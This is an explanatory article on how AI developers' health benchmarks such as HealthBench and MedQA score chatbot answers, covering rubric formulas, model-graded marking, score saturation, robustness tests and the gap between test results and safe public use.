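# Health benchmarks built by AI developers as a case for wider medical use of chatbots

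## What a health benchmark is and what developers use it to show

A health benchmark tests AI models on a fixed set of medical tasks and scores all their answers the same way, which makes the models easy to compare. Universities and AI companies have both built such tests. A benchmark is developer-authored when the company that designed, funded and published it also makes some of the models being tested.

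The main example in health is HealthBench. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released it in May 2025 with 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, developed with the help of 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which uses tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. The company has cited its own health tests when launching health features for the public. How well a score can support such a launch depends first on how the score is produced.

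### From a question to a score

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a good and a bad answer to an everyday health question (OpenAI, 2025). The user gets dizzy and cannot see when standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. The good answer explains that the typical cause is orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing. It lists dehydration, certain medicines and heart or nerve conditions as common reasons for the drop, suggests standing up slowly, and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. The bad answer gives an unqualified diagnosis: "You have orthostatic hypotension."

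A multiple-choice exam could check only whether a model picks orthostatic hypotension from a list, and on that count both answers are right. To tell them apart, a benchmark needs a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for scoring one answer. Here is an invented rubric for the dizziness question (HealthBench's own criteria differ from case to case):

| Criterion | Points | Longer answer | One-line answer |
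|---|---|---|---|
| Names orthostatic hypotension as a cause | 5 | met | met |
| Mentions common reasons for it, such as dehydration or medicines | 3 | met | not met |
| Suggests standing up slowly | 2 | met | not met |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 5 | met | not met |
| Presents a diagnosis as certain | −4 | not met | met |
| Total, out of a possible 15 | | 15 (100%) | 1 (7%) |

The percentage depends on the rubric as much as on the answer. Suppose a physician on the project adds a criterion worth 4 points because they think a good reply should also ask which medicines the person takes. The longer answer doesn't ask this, so the same answer now earns 15 points out of 19, or 79%.

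Somebody also has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Physicians could do it, but they would have to check tens of thousands of criteria again for every new model. Developers therefore use a second language model (the kind of program that underlies a chatbot) to check answers against the rubric. HealthBench used GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe this practice, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. The practice scales far more easily than human review, which they still treat as the gold standard, although human reviewers do not always agree with one another. A grader has little room for error in checking whether an answer suggests standing up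 slowly, but needs more judgement to decide whether it presents a diagnosis as certain.

### How many people ask

OpenAI's announcements prominently feature the size of its health audience. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) put it at over 230 million people a week, based on an analysis of de-identified conversations. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated that figure in June. Five weeks later, on 23 July, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gave more than 300 million. The June figure may have been old, so it is hard to tell whether the increase took five weeks or half a year.

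These are the company's own counts, and "health and wellness" is a broad category. A second OpenAI publication from January, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), gives a little more detail. It reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concerned healthcare. Of more than 800 million regular users, one in four sent such a message each week, and more than 40 million did so each day. The weekly share comes to about 200 million people, which is reasonably close to the other January figure. Not all of these messages were medical questions like the one about dizziness. Between 1.6 and 1.9 million a week were about health insurance, such as comparing plans, disputing bills and handling claims.

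In the same publication, OpenAI also makes a case about access to care. It found that in the United States, seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over half an hour's drive from a general hospital. The first figure is weaker evidence than the second, because OpenAI defined clinic hours as 8 am to 5 pm, and more than six in ten conversations would fall outside those hours if people asked their questions evenly around the clock. Still, for someone who feels dizzy at midnight in rural Wyoming, the alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or a long wait, and any fair assessment of the chatbot has to take that into account.

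The one check on usage from outside the company is a Rutgers University analysis of 3.9 million ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 volunteers in the United States, covering July 2025 to June 2026. Health was the leading topic, reaching 22% of conversations with nutrition, exercise and emotional support included, according to MixNews' *О чем люди говорят с ChatGPT* (2026). Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* reports that 20% of the health conversations sought emotional support, 17% sought general health information, and 15% concerned illnesses and treatments. That last group is roughly 3% of all conversations. The 22% is compatible with OpenAI's 5%, because the first is a share of conversations on a broad definition of health and the second is a share of messages on a narrower one. The researchers warned against extending their results to all users, because people who volunteer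 their chats may not be typical.

Even on the narrow reading, the numbers are very large, which raises the stakes of the testing. At 300 million people a week, an improvement that helps one person in a thousand, or a fault that harms one in a thousand, affects 300,000 people.

### What the rules permit, what the model does, what the company sells

Public discussion of medical chatbots tends to run together three things that can change independently of one another.

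A usage policy is a developer's written rules on what its models may be used for. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since 20 November 2026, forbids customers to build or offer tools that give other people the kind of tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Someone can ask ChatGPT about their own dizziness without breaking this rule, but a start-up that sold an automated dizziness clinic with no clinician involved would probably break it.

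What ChatGPT actually writes in reply to the dizziness question can differ from what OpenAI intends. The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for how it wants its models to behave, as the company explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI wanted its models to inform people on medical matters without giving the definitive advice that belongs to a licensed professional, and to add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to seek qualified help, or both. *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models with their developers' written specifications, mainly by having a developer's own model judge the answers. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's specification 79% of the time on average, and less often on regulated advice, the category that includes medicine.

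A company's marketing describes the uses it offers a product for. In January 2026, OpenAI presented ChatGPT Health as help with understanding test results, preparing for appointments and following patterns over time, and stated that it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Users can still ask it for a diagnosis, and how it responds is a question of behaviour rather than marketing.

The three are easily mixed up. For example, on 29 October 2025 OpenAI reworded its usage policy, with a line on tailored advice that requires a licence. Many people took this rule for users as a description of the chatbot and concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. CTV News ran the headline *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. OpenAI told the broadcaster that this was "not a new change to our terms". In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer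 medical and legal advice*, Karan Singhal, who leads the company's work on health, added that the model's behaviour had not changed.

A benchmark bears directly on behaviour alone. Getting from a good score to a looser rule or a more ambitious product takes further argument.

### The argument from test to permission

Parts of that argument appear in several OpenAI documents. In January 2026 the company offered HealthBench as assurance that the model behind ChatGPT Health performs well on the tasks people need help with, such as having lab results explained in plain language. In June it reported that the model available to free users now performed nearly as well as its best models on health evaluations, and that more people could therefore benefit. Between those two statements, OpenAI published *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a set of policy proposals addressed to the US Food and Drug Administration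 (FDA), which regulates medical devices. It asked for a way to demonstrate that AI systems are safe and effective through appropriate data, representative clinical scenarios and monitoring after release. It also argued that if developers can limit the risk, the agency should not demand exhaustive evidence for each medical condition. An earlier OpenAI text had called data on every potential disease neither feasible nor necessary.

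Together, these parts form a four-step argument. This arrangement is a reconstruction, and OpenAI qualifies its claims, saying for example that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace medical professionals.

1. The model scores well on the benchmark.
2. So it has the competence in question.
3. So it is fit for the health questions that the public asks.
4. So wider use is justified.

"Wider use" can mean a product for more people, a more permissive usage policy, fewer warnings in the answers, or lighter review by a regulator. Each of these needs separate support, and evidence for one does little to justify the others.

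The first step needs a reliable score. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and the phrasing of a question can shift the result, so McKinney and colleagues recommend repeated runs with fixed settings. They also recommend using the same grader throughout a study, ideally from a different model family than the models under test, because models can be strongly biased towards output from their own family. Physicians should re-mark a sample, and the rate at which they agree with each other is the baseline for judging the grader. Contamination can also make scores less reliable. Once a benchmark is public, its questions may end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then be partly due to a model having seen the test.

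Once the score is reliable, the second step requires that the test measure the right ability. Psychologists and educational testers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark result is always an inference, although developers often present it as a direct measurement, because treating a score as evidence of capability requires already having a theory of what being capable at the task consists in. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is succeeding with it on a given occasion. A benchmark records performances. In the dizziness case, a model might reliably write an excellent reply to one complete and well-phrased message. If the ability at issue is finding out why a particular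 person gets dizzy, it includes asking about what the person left out, perhaps a new blood-pressure tablet, and a test made only of complete messages would not measure that.

The third step goes from the model's performance on a test to its use by the public, and it calls for evidence from that use. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a well-supported claim about a model's capability does not show that a benchmark result will hold in practice. McKinney and colleagues separate benchmarks from evaluation in use for a similar reason. They describe a ladder of evidence that starts with benchmarks on past data. Silent deployment is higher up, where a model runs on live cases but its output does not affect patients' care, and trials that randomly assign care with or without the model are at the top. They also point out that consumer health tools commonly involve no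 clinician, so users make the decisions themselves. Someone who reads the good answer about dizziness may stop after the first sentence, or may not recognise their own fainting spells as "severe". Only a study with real users could establish how often that happens.

The fourth step requires a standard set in advance. A new model that beats the old one passes only if it also reaches a score that someone had already decided was enough. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends fixing the required evidence before testing wherever feasible, with help from experts in the field and the people who would bear the consequences. It argues that no single level of accuracy suits every purpose, because the right level depends on the claim, how severe the errors are, whom they affect, whether they can be reversed, and what the realistic alternatives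 are. For dizziness on standing, a developer might commit in advance to requiring that its chatbot recommend prompt medical care in at least 99 of 100 test cases where the cause is a dangerous heart rhythm. The figure is invented, and a cardiologist might want a stricter one, but the cardiologist and the developer could debate it before anyone had seen the results.

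## Medical exam scores cited at model launches

Before AI companies wrote their own health benchmarks, they reported how well their models answered questions meant for medical students. A model's medical exam score is the share of multiple-choice questions, in the style of a doctors' licensing exam, that it answers correctly. Unlike grading with a rubric, this scoring doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is good enough. But it is hard to tell what a high score implies about a chatbot that talks to patients.

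### How the exam works

The best-known question set is MedQA, which Jin and colleagues published in 2021. Its questions imitate the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each one describes a patient and offers several answers, only one of them correct. Here is an invented example, based on the dizziness case:

> A 68-year-old man has felt dizzy on standing for two weeks. He started a new blood-pressure tablet three weeks ago. His blood pressure is 138/84 lying down and 108/70 after two minutes on his feet. His heart sounds and heart tracing are normal. What is the most likely cause?
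>
> (A) inner-ear disease (B) orthostatic hypotension (C) a narrowed heart valve (D) panic attacks (E) epilepsy

The model returns a letter and a program compares it with the answer key. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a typical set-up in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*. They told each model that it was taking a closed-book medical exam, asked for one letter, and forbade any explanation. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, so random guessing among five options earns about 20%.

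The dizziness question already includes information about new medicines, two blood pressure readings and the results of a heart check, so the model doesn't have to find out any of this.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) puts the pass threshold of the US exam at 60%. Besides passing the exam, American doctors need a medical degree and, before they practise independently, a period of hospital training in which senior colleagues supervise how they question patients, examine them and decide what to do. The written exam can largely leave out bedside skills because these supervisors check them. A model that scores 60% on MedQA has met only one of these requirements, and only loosely, because MedQA is an imitation of the exam.

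### Med-PaLM, GPT-4 and the ceiling

Google's Med-PaLM, from late 2022, was among the first language models adapted to answer medical questions. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (Berger, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) describes its exam results as promising but below expert level. Google's researchers introduced the model together with MultiMedQA, which combined six existing question sets with a new set of health questions that people search for online. The existing sets covered professional exams, biomedical research and consumer questions. The researchers also had people rate the model's written answers for accuracy, possible harm and bias.

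Med-PaLM 2 followed in 2023 and scored "up to 86.5%" on MedQA, according to Berger and colleagues, who cite Google's paper. Pan and colleagues list it among the systems above 90%, which is inconsistent with that figure. The score was accompanied by a claim that clinicians often preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. That preference is evidence about written answers and is independent of the exam score.

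The "up to" matters because an exam score depends partly on how the testers put the questions. Someone with a health question usually asks one chatbot once, but Med-PaLM 2 used techniques such as self-consistency, in which a model works through the same question several times and its most frequent answer counts. Berger and colleagues describe two later examples. OpenMedLM used careful prompting to get an openly available general model to 72.6% on MedQA, with no additional medical training. MDTeamGPT reached 90.1% by simulating a consultation between several specialists.

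OpenAI released GPT-4, its general-purpose model, in the same year as Med-PaLM 2. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on GPT-4 by Nori and colleagues, along with Google's work, for the statement that language models had achieved expert-level performance on standardised licensing exams. This claim is limited to exam performance, and no exam score could establish that a model is an expert in medicine.

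As models improved, the scores bunched together near the top. Item response theory, which Luo and colleagues borrow from educational testing, gives a simple account of why this happens. It models the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1 and two models have abilities of 3 and 4. On an easy question, with b at 0, their chances of success are 95% and 98%. On a hard one, with b at 3, they are 50% and 73%. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but a test full of easy questions turns it into 3 percentage points instead of 23.

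The strongest models had probably saturated MedQA by spring 2025. Pan and colleagues write that the test is widely considered saturated, and they found that four models scored above 90% even after a change to the instructions made the task slightly harder. All four (o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) came out between January and April of that year.

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a *Nature Medicine* study that shows the bunching of scores. Researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared three general-purpose models with two tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 500 MedQA-style questions and 500 HealthBench items.

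| System | MedQA-style questions (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On 500 MedQA exam questions, Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence by three questions, or 0.6 percentage points. On HealthBench, the same two systems were more than 14 points apart. The exam could still separate some systems, since Gemini's 9-point lead over UpToDate is too large to put down to luck. But a developer whose new model scored 95% could no longer use MedQA to show much improvement over its predecessor.

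Launch announcements have changed accordingly. When OpenAI brought GPT-5.5 Instant to free users in June 2026, it credited "physician-led evaluation". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* lists the evidence as HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, monitoring of live conversations and a comparison with physicians' answers. This evidence includes doctor-written rubrics, where an earlier launch might have included exam questions.

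### Changing the questions

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly because it understands the case or because something else in the question gives the answer away. One way to tell is to alter the question and see whether the model's answer changes when it should. Researchers did this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models of 2025, mainly using questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* that pair a short case with an image, such as a scan or a photograph. MedQA has no images, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

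In the first test, removing the images lowered GPT-5's score on 1,141 *JAMA* questions from 86.6% to 82.9%, and its score on 743 NEJM questions from 80.9% to 67.6%. Clinicians who reviewed the question sets judged that most of the *JAMA* cases could be solved from the text. The small drop on *JAMA* therefore mainly shows that those questions are a poor test of reading images, and it need not count against the model.

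To deal with that problem, the researchers next picked out by hand NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the picture. A model that sees only the text should score around 20% on them. GPT-5 scored 37.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did about as well. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it mostly declined to choose. Declining scored worst on the exam, although it is surely the best response for a medical adviser who is asked about a missing scan.

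Then they altered the answer options on the same hand-picked questions. They shuffled the order, put the word "unknown" in place of one wrong option, or swapped between one and four of the wrong options for other plausible ones. The correct answer was on the list every time. GPT-5's scores moved as follows:

| Change to the options | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
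| New order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| "Unknown" in place of one wrong option | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| One new wrong option | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two new wrong options | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three new wrong options | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| Four new wrong options | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the picture, GPT-5's advantage over guessing shrank with each wrong option replaced and vanished once all four were new. The case description and the correct answer stayed the same, so the original wrong options must have helped the model. The researchers attributed this to shallow patterns in the wording, but contamination could have the same effect.

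The other rows are less troubling. The rise with "unknown" is unsurprising, because a model that rules out one option can guess among the other four and be right 25% of the time instead of 20%. The right-hand column is partly good news for GPT-5. Its score with the picture rose to 90.9%, presumably because the new wrong options were easier to rule out by looking at the image, which means it was making some use of the image.

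In the last of the scored tests, the researchers replaced the picture with one that fitted a wrong option and left the text and options unchanged. A model that reads the picture should switch to that option. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. In the dizziness question, this would be like attaching a heart tracing that shows a dangerous rhythm and still getting the answer "orthostatic hypotension". The errors are partly excusable, since the written case may still have pointed to the original diagnosis, and a careful doctor might also hesitate when the text and the image disagree.

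The researchers also read the models' explanations for their choices. In some cases, a model chose the correct letter but described features that were not in the picture. An exam scored only on the letter gives those answers full marks, but a patient would also read the explanation.

These were the best models of 2025, and their successors may well be harder to mislead. Still, text-only questions have a similar weakness. Pan and colleagues gave 16 models the MedQA questions with one altered instruction, telling them that more than one option could be correct. The median score fell from 86% to 80%, and 14 of the 16 models stayed above the 60% pass threshold. But the scores of three models fell by more than 35%, including MedGemma, which Google built for medical use. When the same team had software search for misleading changes over up to five rounds, a median of 94% of initially correct answers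 became wrong. The software was looking for changes that cause errors, so this figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into them.

### From a passed exam to advice for patients

A low exam score is still informative, because a chatbot that doesn't know which drugs lower blood pressure can't give good advice about dizziness, however well it communicates. The questions also come from outside the companies. A developer that cites MedQA hasn't chosen the criteria or used its own model to mark the answers.

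There is also some evidence that systems with higher exam scores give better answers to physicians' questions. In the *Nature Medicine* study, twelve clinicians reviewed answers to 100 real questions from physicians without knowing which system had written them. They rated the three general-purpose models, which had the top three exam scores, above the two clinical tools.

In a broader check, Luo and colleagues ranked 71 models by accuracy on 1,100 exam questions from MedQA and two similar sets, and compared the ranking with those from other tests that had covered some of the same models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, this is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and a τ of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on three pairs in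 four. The last column gives the share of pairs in agreement for each τ.

| Exam ranking compared with | Models in both | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 8 | 0.55 | 77% |
| Safety of medical answers | 14 | 0.51 | 75% |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.46 | 73% |
| Experts' preferences between answers | 21 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Writing clinical notes | 14 | 0.34 | 67% |
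| Summarising notes | 14 | −0.30 | 35% |

Defenders of exam scores can fairly cite the first four rows. When two models are compared, the one with the higher exam score also does better on HealthBench about three times in four, while random guessing would pick the better model half the time. The results for notes are weaker, and with only 14 models they could be due to chance.

However, the 71 models ranged from very small ones to some of the largest available. Almost any sensible test will rank a large, modern model above a tiny one, so agreement is likely to be lower among models that all score above 90%. When Luo and colleagues took the difficulty of each question into account, agreement with the experts' preferences rose only from 0.44 to 0.48, which suggests that the limit lies in the content of the questions rather than how they are scored.

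A ranking also can't settle whether the best model is good enough. The same exam score is weaker evidence of practical skill in a language model than in a person. A person who knows the causes of dizziness has usually learned them on a course that also involved talking to dizzy patients, while a model can learn them from text alone. Defenders can point out that society lets people practise medicine partly on the strength of this kind of exam, and that models now beat the pass mark by 30 points or more. The models may have the practical skills too, but somebody has to test them separately.

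Luo and colleagues checked whether the questions within each of their 11 topics measured a single ability. If they did, models that did well on some of a topic's questions would also tend to do well on the rest. Of the 100 questions they started with in each topic, between 55 and 69 passed the check in most topics, but only 31 passed in communication skills. They advise caution with scores in that topic, which is probably the one closest to what health chatbots mostly do.

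HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases presented in stages. When the models had all the data, they failed to name the final diagnosis less than 40% of the time. Every model failed more than 80% of the time at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Rao said that models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case, when there isn't much information". The group included models as old as Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The pattern is still relevant because a message to a chatbot usually resembles the start of a case, whereas an exam question resembles the end.

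Results on clinical paperwork are similar, though less relevant to advice for the public. BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses text from health records, case reports and consultations. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), top models that can score about 92 on medical exams reached at most 44.8% on BRIDGE. The two scores are on different scales, so the gap between them does not measure lost ability, and the BRIDGE result is hard to judge without knowing what clinicians would score on the same tasks. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical work into five categories, including clinical decisions, note-writing and communication with patients, and argues that near-perfect exam scores do not adequately reflect the variety of real practice.

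*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that developers use benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify putting them into use. The paper points out that many health AI systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results have helped patients. On this view, a 95% on MedQA is a good reason to test a chatbot in a trial with members of the public, like the one researchers at Oxford ran, in which people have to describe their own symptoms and decide what to do with the reply.

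## How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

On HealthBench, a model answers health questions in its own words instead of choosing from multiple-choice options. OpenAI makes about ten yes-or-no decisions about each reply, converts them into points, and averages the results over thousands of conversations to get a single percentage.

### The conversations and their rubrics

Each of the 5,000 test items is a conversation that ends with a message from the user. Some contain only that message, while others include several earlier messages between the user and a chatbot, which are the same for every model tested. OpenAI, as quoted by HTN, describes the model's task as "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message". The model writes only one reply, so it can earn points for asking a good question but never receives an answer.

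The users in these conversations are presented as members of the public or health professionals, but few are real people. OpenAI produced the conversations partly by having a language model write them and partly by having people look for questions that models answer badly, according to Fierce Healthcare. It then selected for difficulty, so a model's average on HealthBench is probably lower than it would be on a random sample of ordinary health chats.

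The 262 physicians who worked on the project have practised in 60 countries and cover 26 specialties. Reports differ on what the figure of 49 languages refers to. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* gives it as the number of languages in the conversations, while HLTH's *OpenAI Launches HealthBench to Evaluate Healthcare AI Safety* (2025) gives it as the number the physicians know. HLTH's claim is more modest and does not establish how many of the conversations are in a language other than English.

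The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total and an average of just under ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults such as false statements or harmful suggestions.

### Seven themes and five axes

OpenAI sorts the conversations into seven themes. The counts below come from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source copy of the benchmark.

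| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits the advice to local diseases, customs and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Admits what is unclear about the case or the evidence |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Suits its language to a layperson or a clinician |
| Context seeking | 594 | Asks for important details that the user left out |
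| Emergency referrals | 482 | Sends people to urgent care when they need it, and only then |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Summarises notes, reads lab results or drafts documents accurately |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives as much detail as the question calls for |

Every conversation has the same weight in the final average, so these counts also determine each theme's share of the score. Global health counts for more than twice as much as emergencies. Suppose a model scores 60% in every theme, and an update then halves its score on emergencies. Its overall score drops only to 57.1%, and a gain of 13 points on global health would bring it back to 60%, though the updated model would presumably be worse for someone with chest pain.

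The five axes classify the criteria, not the conversations. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication quality for 8%, and instruction following for 4%. Context awareness includes noticing who the user is and asking questions when necessary.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that an accurate reply may still be inadequate because it leaves out an important risk or the next step. Completeness is the largest axis, so thorough replies tend to do well, which is one reason OpenAI now corrects its scores for length.

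### The formula

The automatic grader, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the model's reply and one criterion, and judges whether the reply meets that criterion. It repeats this separately for each criterion, and a full run takes 48,562 judgments. Neither the grader nor a physician gives the reply an overall mark. According to The Decoder, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

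*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out how the decisions become a score. For one conversation,

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

and the HealthBench score is the average of these over all conversations. For a negative criterion, "met" is bad news, because it means that the reply did the undesirable thing. The negative points appear only above the line. A reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one gets 100%, and a bad enough reply can end up below zero.

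In an invented continuation of the dizziness case, the chatbot has explained the likely cause. The user then says they started a new blood-pressure tablet three weeks ago and asks whether to stop taking it, and three models reply.

| Criterion | Axis | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that blood-pressure tablets can cause dizziness on standing | Accuracy | 6 | met | not met | met |
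| Advises contacting the doctor who prescribed the tablet | Completeness | 5 | not met | met | met |
| Names warning signs that need urgent care, such as fainting | Completeness | 5 | not met | met | met |
| Suggests standing up slowly | Completeness | 4 | met | not met | not met |
| Tells the user to stop the tablet before speaking to the doctor | Accuracy | −6 | not met | not met | met |
| Total, out of a possible 20 | | | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |

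For Reply C, the sum is 6 + 5 + 5 − 6 = 10, and 10 divided by 20 is 50%.

All three replies get the same score, but they would affect the user very differently. Reply A explains the problem without saying whom to ask or when to worry. Reply B sends the user to the right person but explains nothing. Reply C is the most informative, but it is also the only one that could cause serious harm, because stopping some blood-pressure medicines suddenly can make blood pressure rise sharply. The formula adds all the points together, so points earned for good advice can offset points lost for bad advice.

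A breakdown by axis doesn't necessarily distinguish an error from an omission. Inspect Evals calculates an axis score by applying the same formula to the criteria on that axis alone. Reply C then gets 0% for accuracy, because the 6 points for its explanation and the 6-point penalty cancel out, and 71% for completeness. Reply B gets the same two scores. It contains no error, but it earned none of the 6 accuracy points because it left out the explanation.

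Physicians can guard against this by setting large penalties, and for some conversations they did. Ravichandran and colleagues, who tested a medical assistant made by their own company, Synduct, reproduce a case in which a clinician asks for help with a haemophilia patient. The patient is bleeding into a joint, and their blood pressure keeps falling despite treatment. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, and deducts 10 for not doing so. Mentioning fluids is worth 7 points, and giving a specific dose of clotting factor is worth 8.

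The assistant recommended fluids but gave no specific dose and didn't tell the clinician to call for help. The 10-point penalty for omitting the call for help outweighed the 7 points it earned for everything it got right, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25, or −12%. If it had opened with a sentence about calling the intensive care team, it would have scored 17 points, or 68%.

Sources differ on whether a negative score such as −12% counts as zero in the average. Ravichandran and colleagues give pseudocode that sets any negative score to zero before averaging. Inspect Evals and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* both let single conversations stay negative, and the latter describes this as the official protocol. Setting negative scores to zero hides how bad the worst replies are. If a model scores 100% on one conversation and −60% on another, it raises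 the average from 20% to 50%.

It also makes some published comparisons doubtful. Ravichandran and colleagues report 68% for their assistant on HealthBench's hardest conversations, compared with 46% for GPT-5, a figure they took from OpenAI. If they scored their own product as their pseudocode describes, part of that lead may come from how they calculated the score.

### What a score of 50 tells a patient

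A HealthBench score of 50 means that, on average, the model's replies earned half of the points that physicians had made available, after deductions. It does not mean that the model was wrong half the time, since replies A and B both scored 50% without containing a false statement. The same average could come from a model that always does half of what the physicians wanted, or from one that is perfect in half of the conversations and useless in the rest. A patient would probably prefer the first model because its weaknesses are predictable.

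The score is more useful for comparing models. When OpenAI released the benchmark, its o3 model scored 60% and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%. Both were tested with the same conversations, rubrics and grader, so o3's answers included much more of what the physicians were looking for. A patient choosing between the two would have had a decent reason to pick o3.

Luck in the choice of conversations can't explain a gap of that size. Inspect Evals estimates the effect of this luck by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of conversation scores at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 1,000 times and measures how much the averages vary. With 250 conversations, the standard error was about 2 percentage points for most models. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so it should be around 0.4 points for all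 5,000. This error reflects only the selection of conversations, not whether the rubrics reward the right things.

A patient also receives only one reply, so a good average score can hide a bad answer. OpenAI addressed this by testing worst-case performance, where a model answers the same question several times and only its worst reply counts. Suppose a model answers the question about the tablet four times and scores 80%, 70%, 60% and −10%. Its average is 50%, but one user in four gets the reply that scored −10%. OpenAI reported large improvements on this test in its 2025 models and acknowledged that there was more to do.

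Many patients would most like to know how often a chatbot gives advice that could hurt them. Someone could estimate this from the grader's decisions by counting the replies that met a criterion worth, say, −8 points or lower, and publish the share. The estimate would miss any harm that the physicians didn't think of when they wrote the rubric, but patients could understand it without knowing the scoring formula.

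### Hard and Consensus

OpenAI also reports results on two subsets of HealthBench. One, HealthBench Hard, consists of 1,000 conversations on which leading models did badly. These are not necessarily hard for doctors. In one, the user demands a final answer on what is causing a headache and refuses to give any more information. Few doctors would find the medicine difficult, but it is hard to be useful without guessing. According to its makers' own marking, the Synduct assistant managed this by listing possible causes and recommending that the user see a professional.

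HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and a much narrower rubric. It keeps only criteria that a majority of several physicians considered right for the conversation. These cover 34 kinds of behaviour, such as telling users early and clearly to get emergency help when they need it.

The choice of subset makes an enormous difference to the score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives three results for the same model, all corrected for length:

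| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 |
| HealthBench | 51.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 |

A reader could conclude that the model was hopeless at medicine from the first figure alone, or nearly perfect from the last. The Consensus score is good news for users because it suggests that the model usually does what doctors most agree on, and that many of the points it loses on the full benchmark are for criteria with less agreement among doctors.

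Still, the 5 points the Synduct assistant lost on Consensus may matter more to a patient than the 49 it lost on the full test. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example from this subset in which a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is deteriorating fast and that their oxygen level is still dropping. The assistant suggested a drug regimen, extra oxygen and close monitoring, but no emergency referral. It scored 50%, earning 5 points for a relevant reply but missing 5 for the referral, which was the most urgent point.

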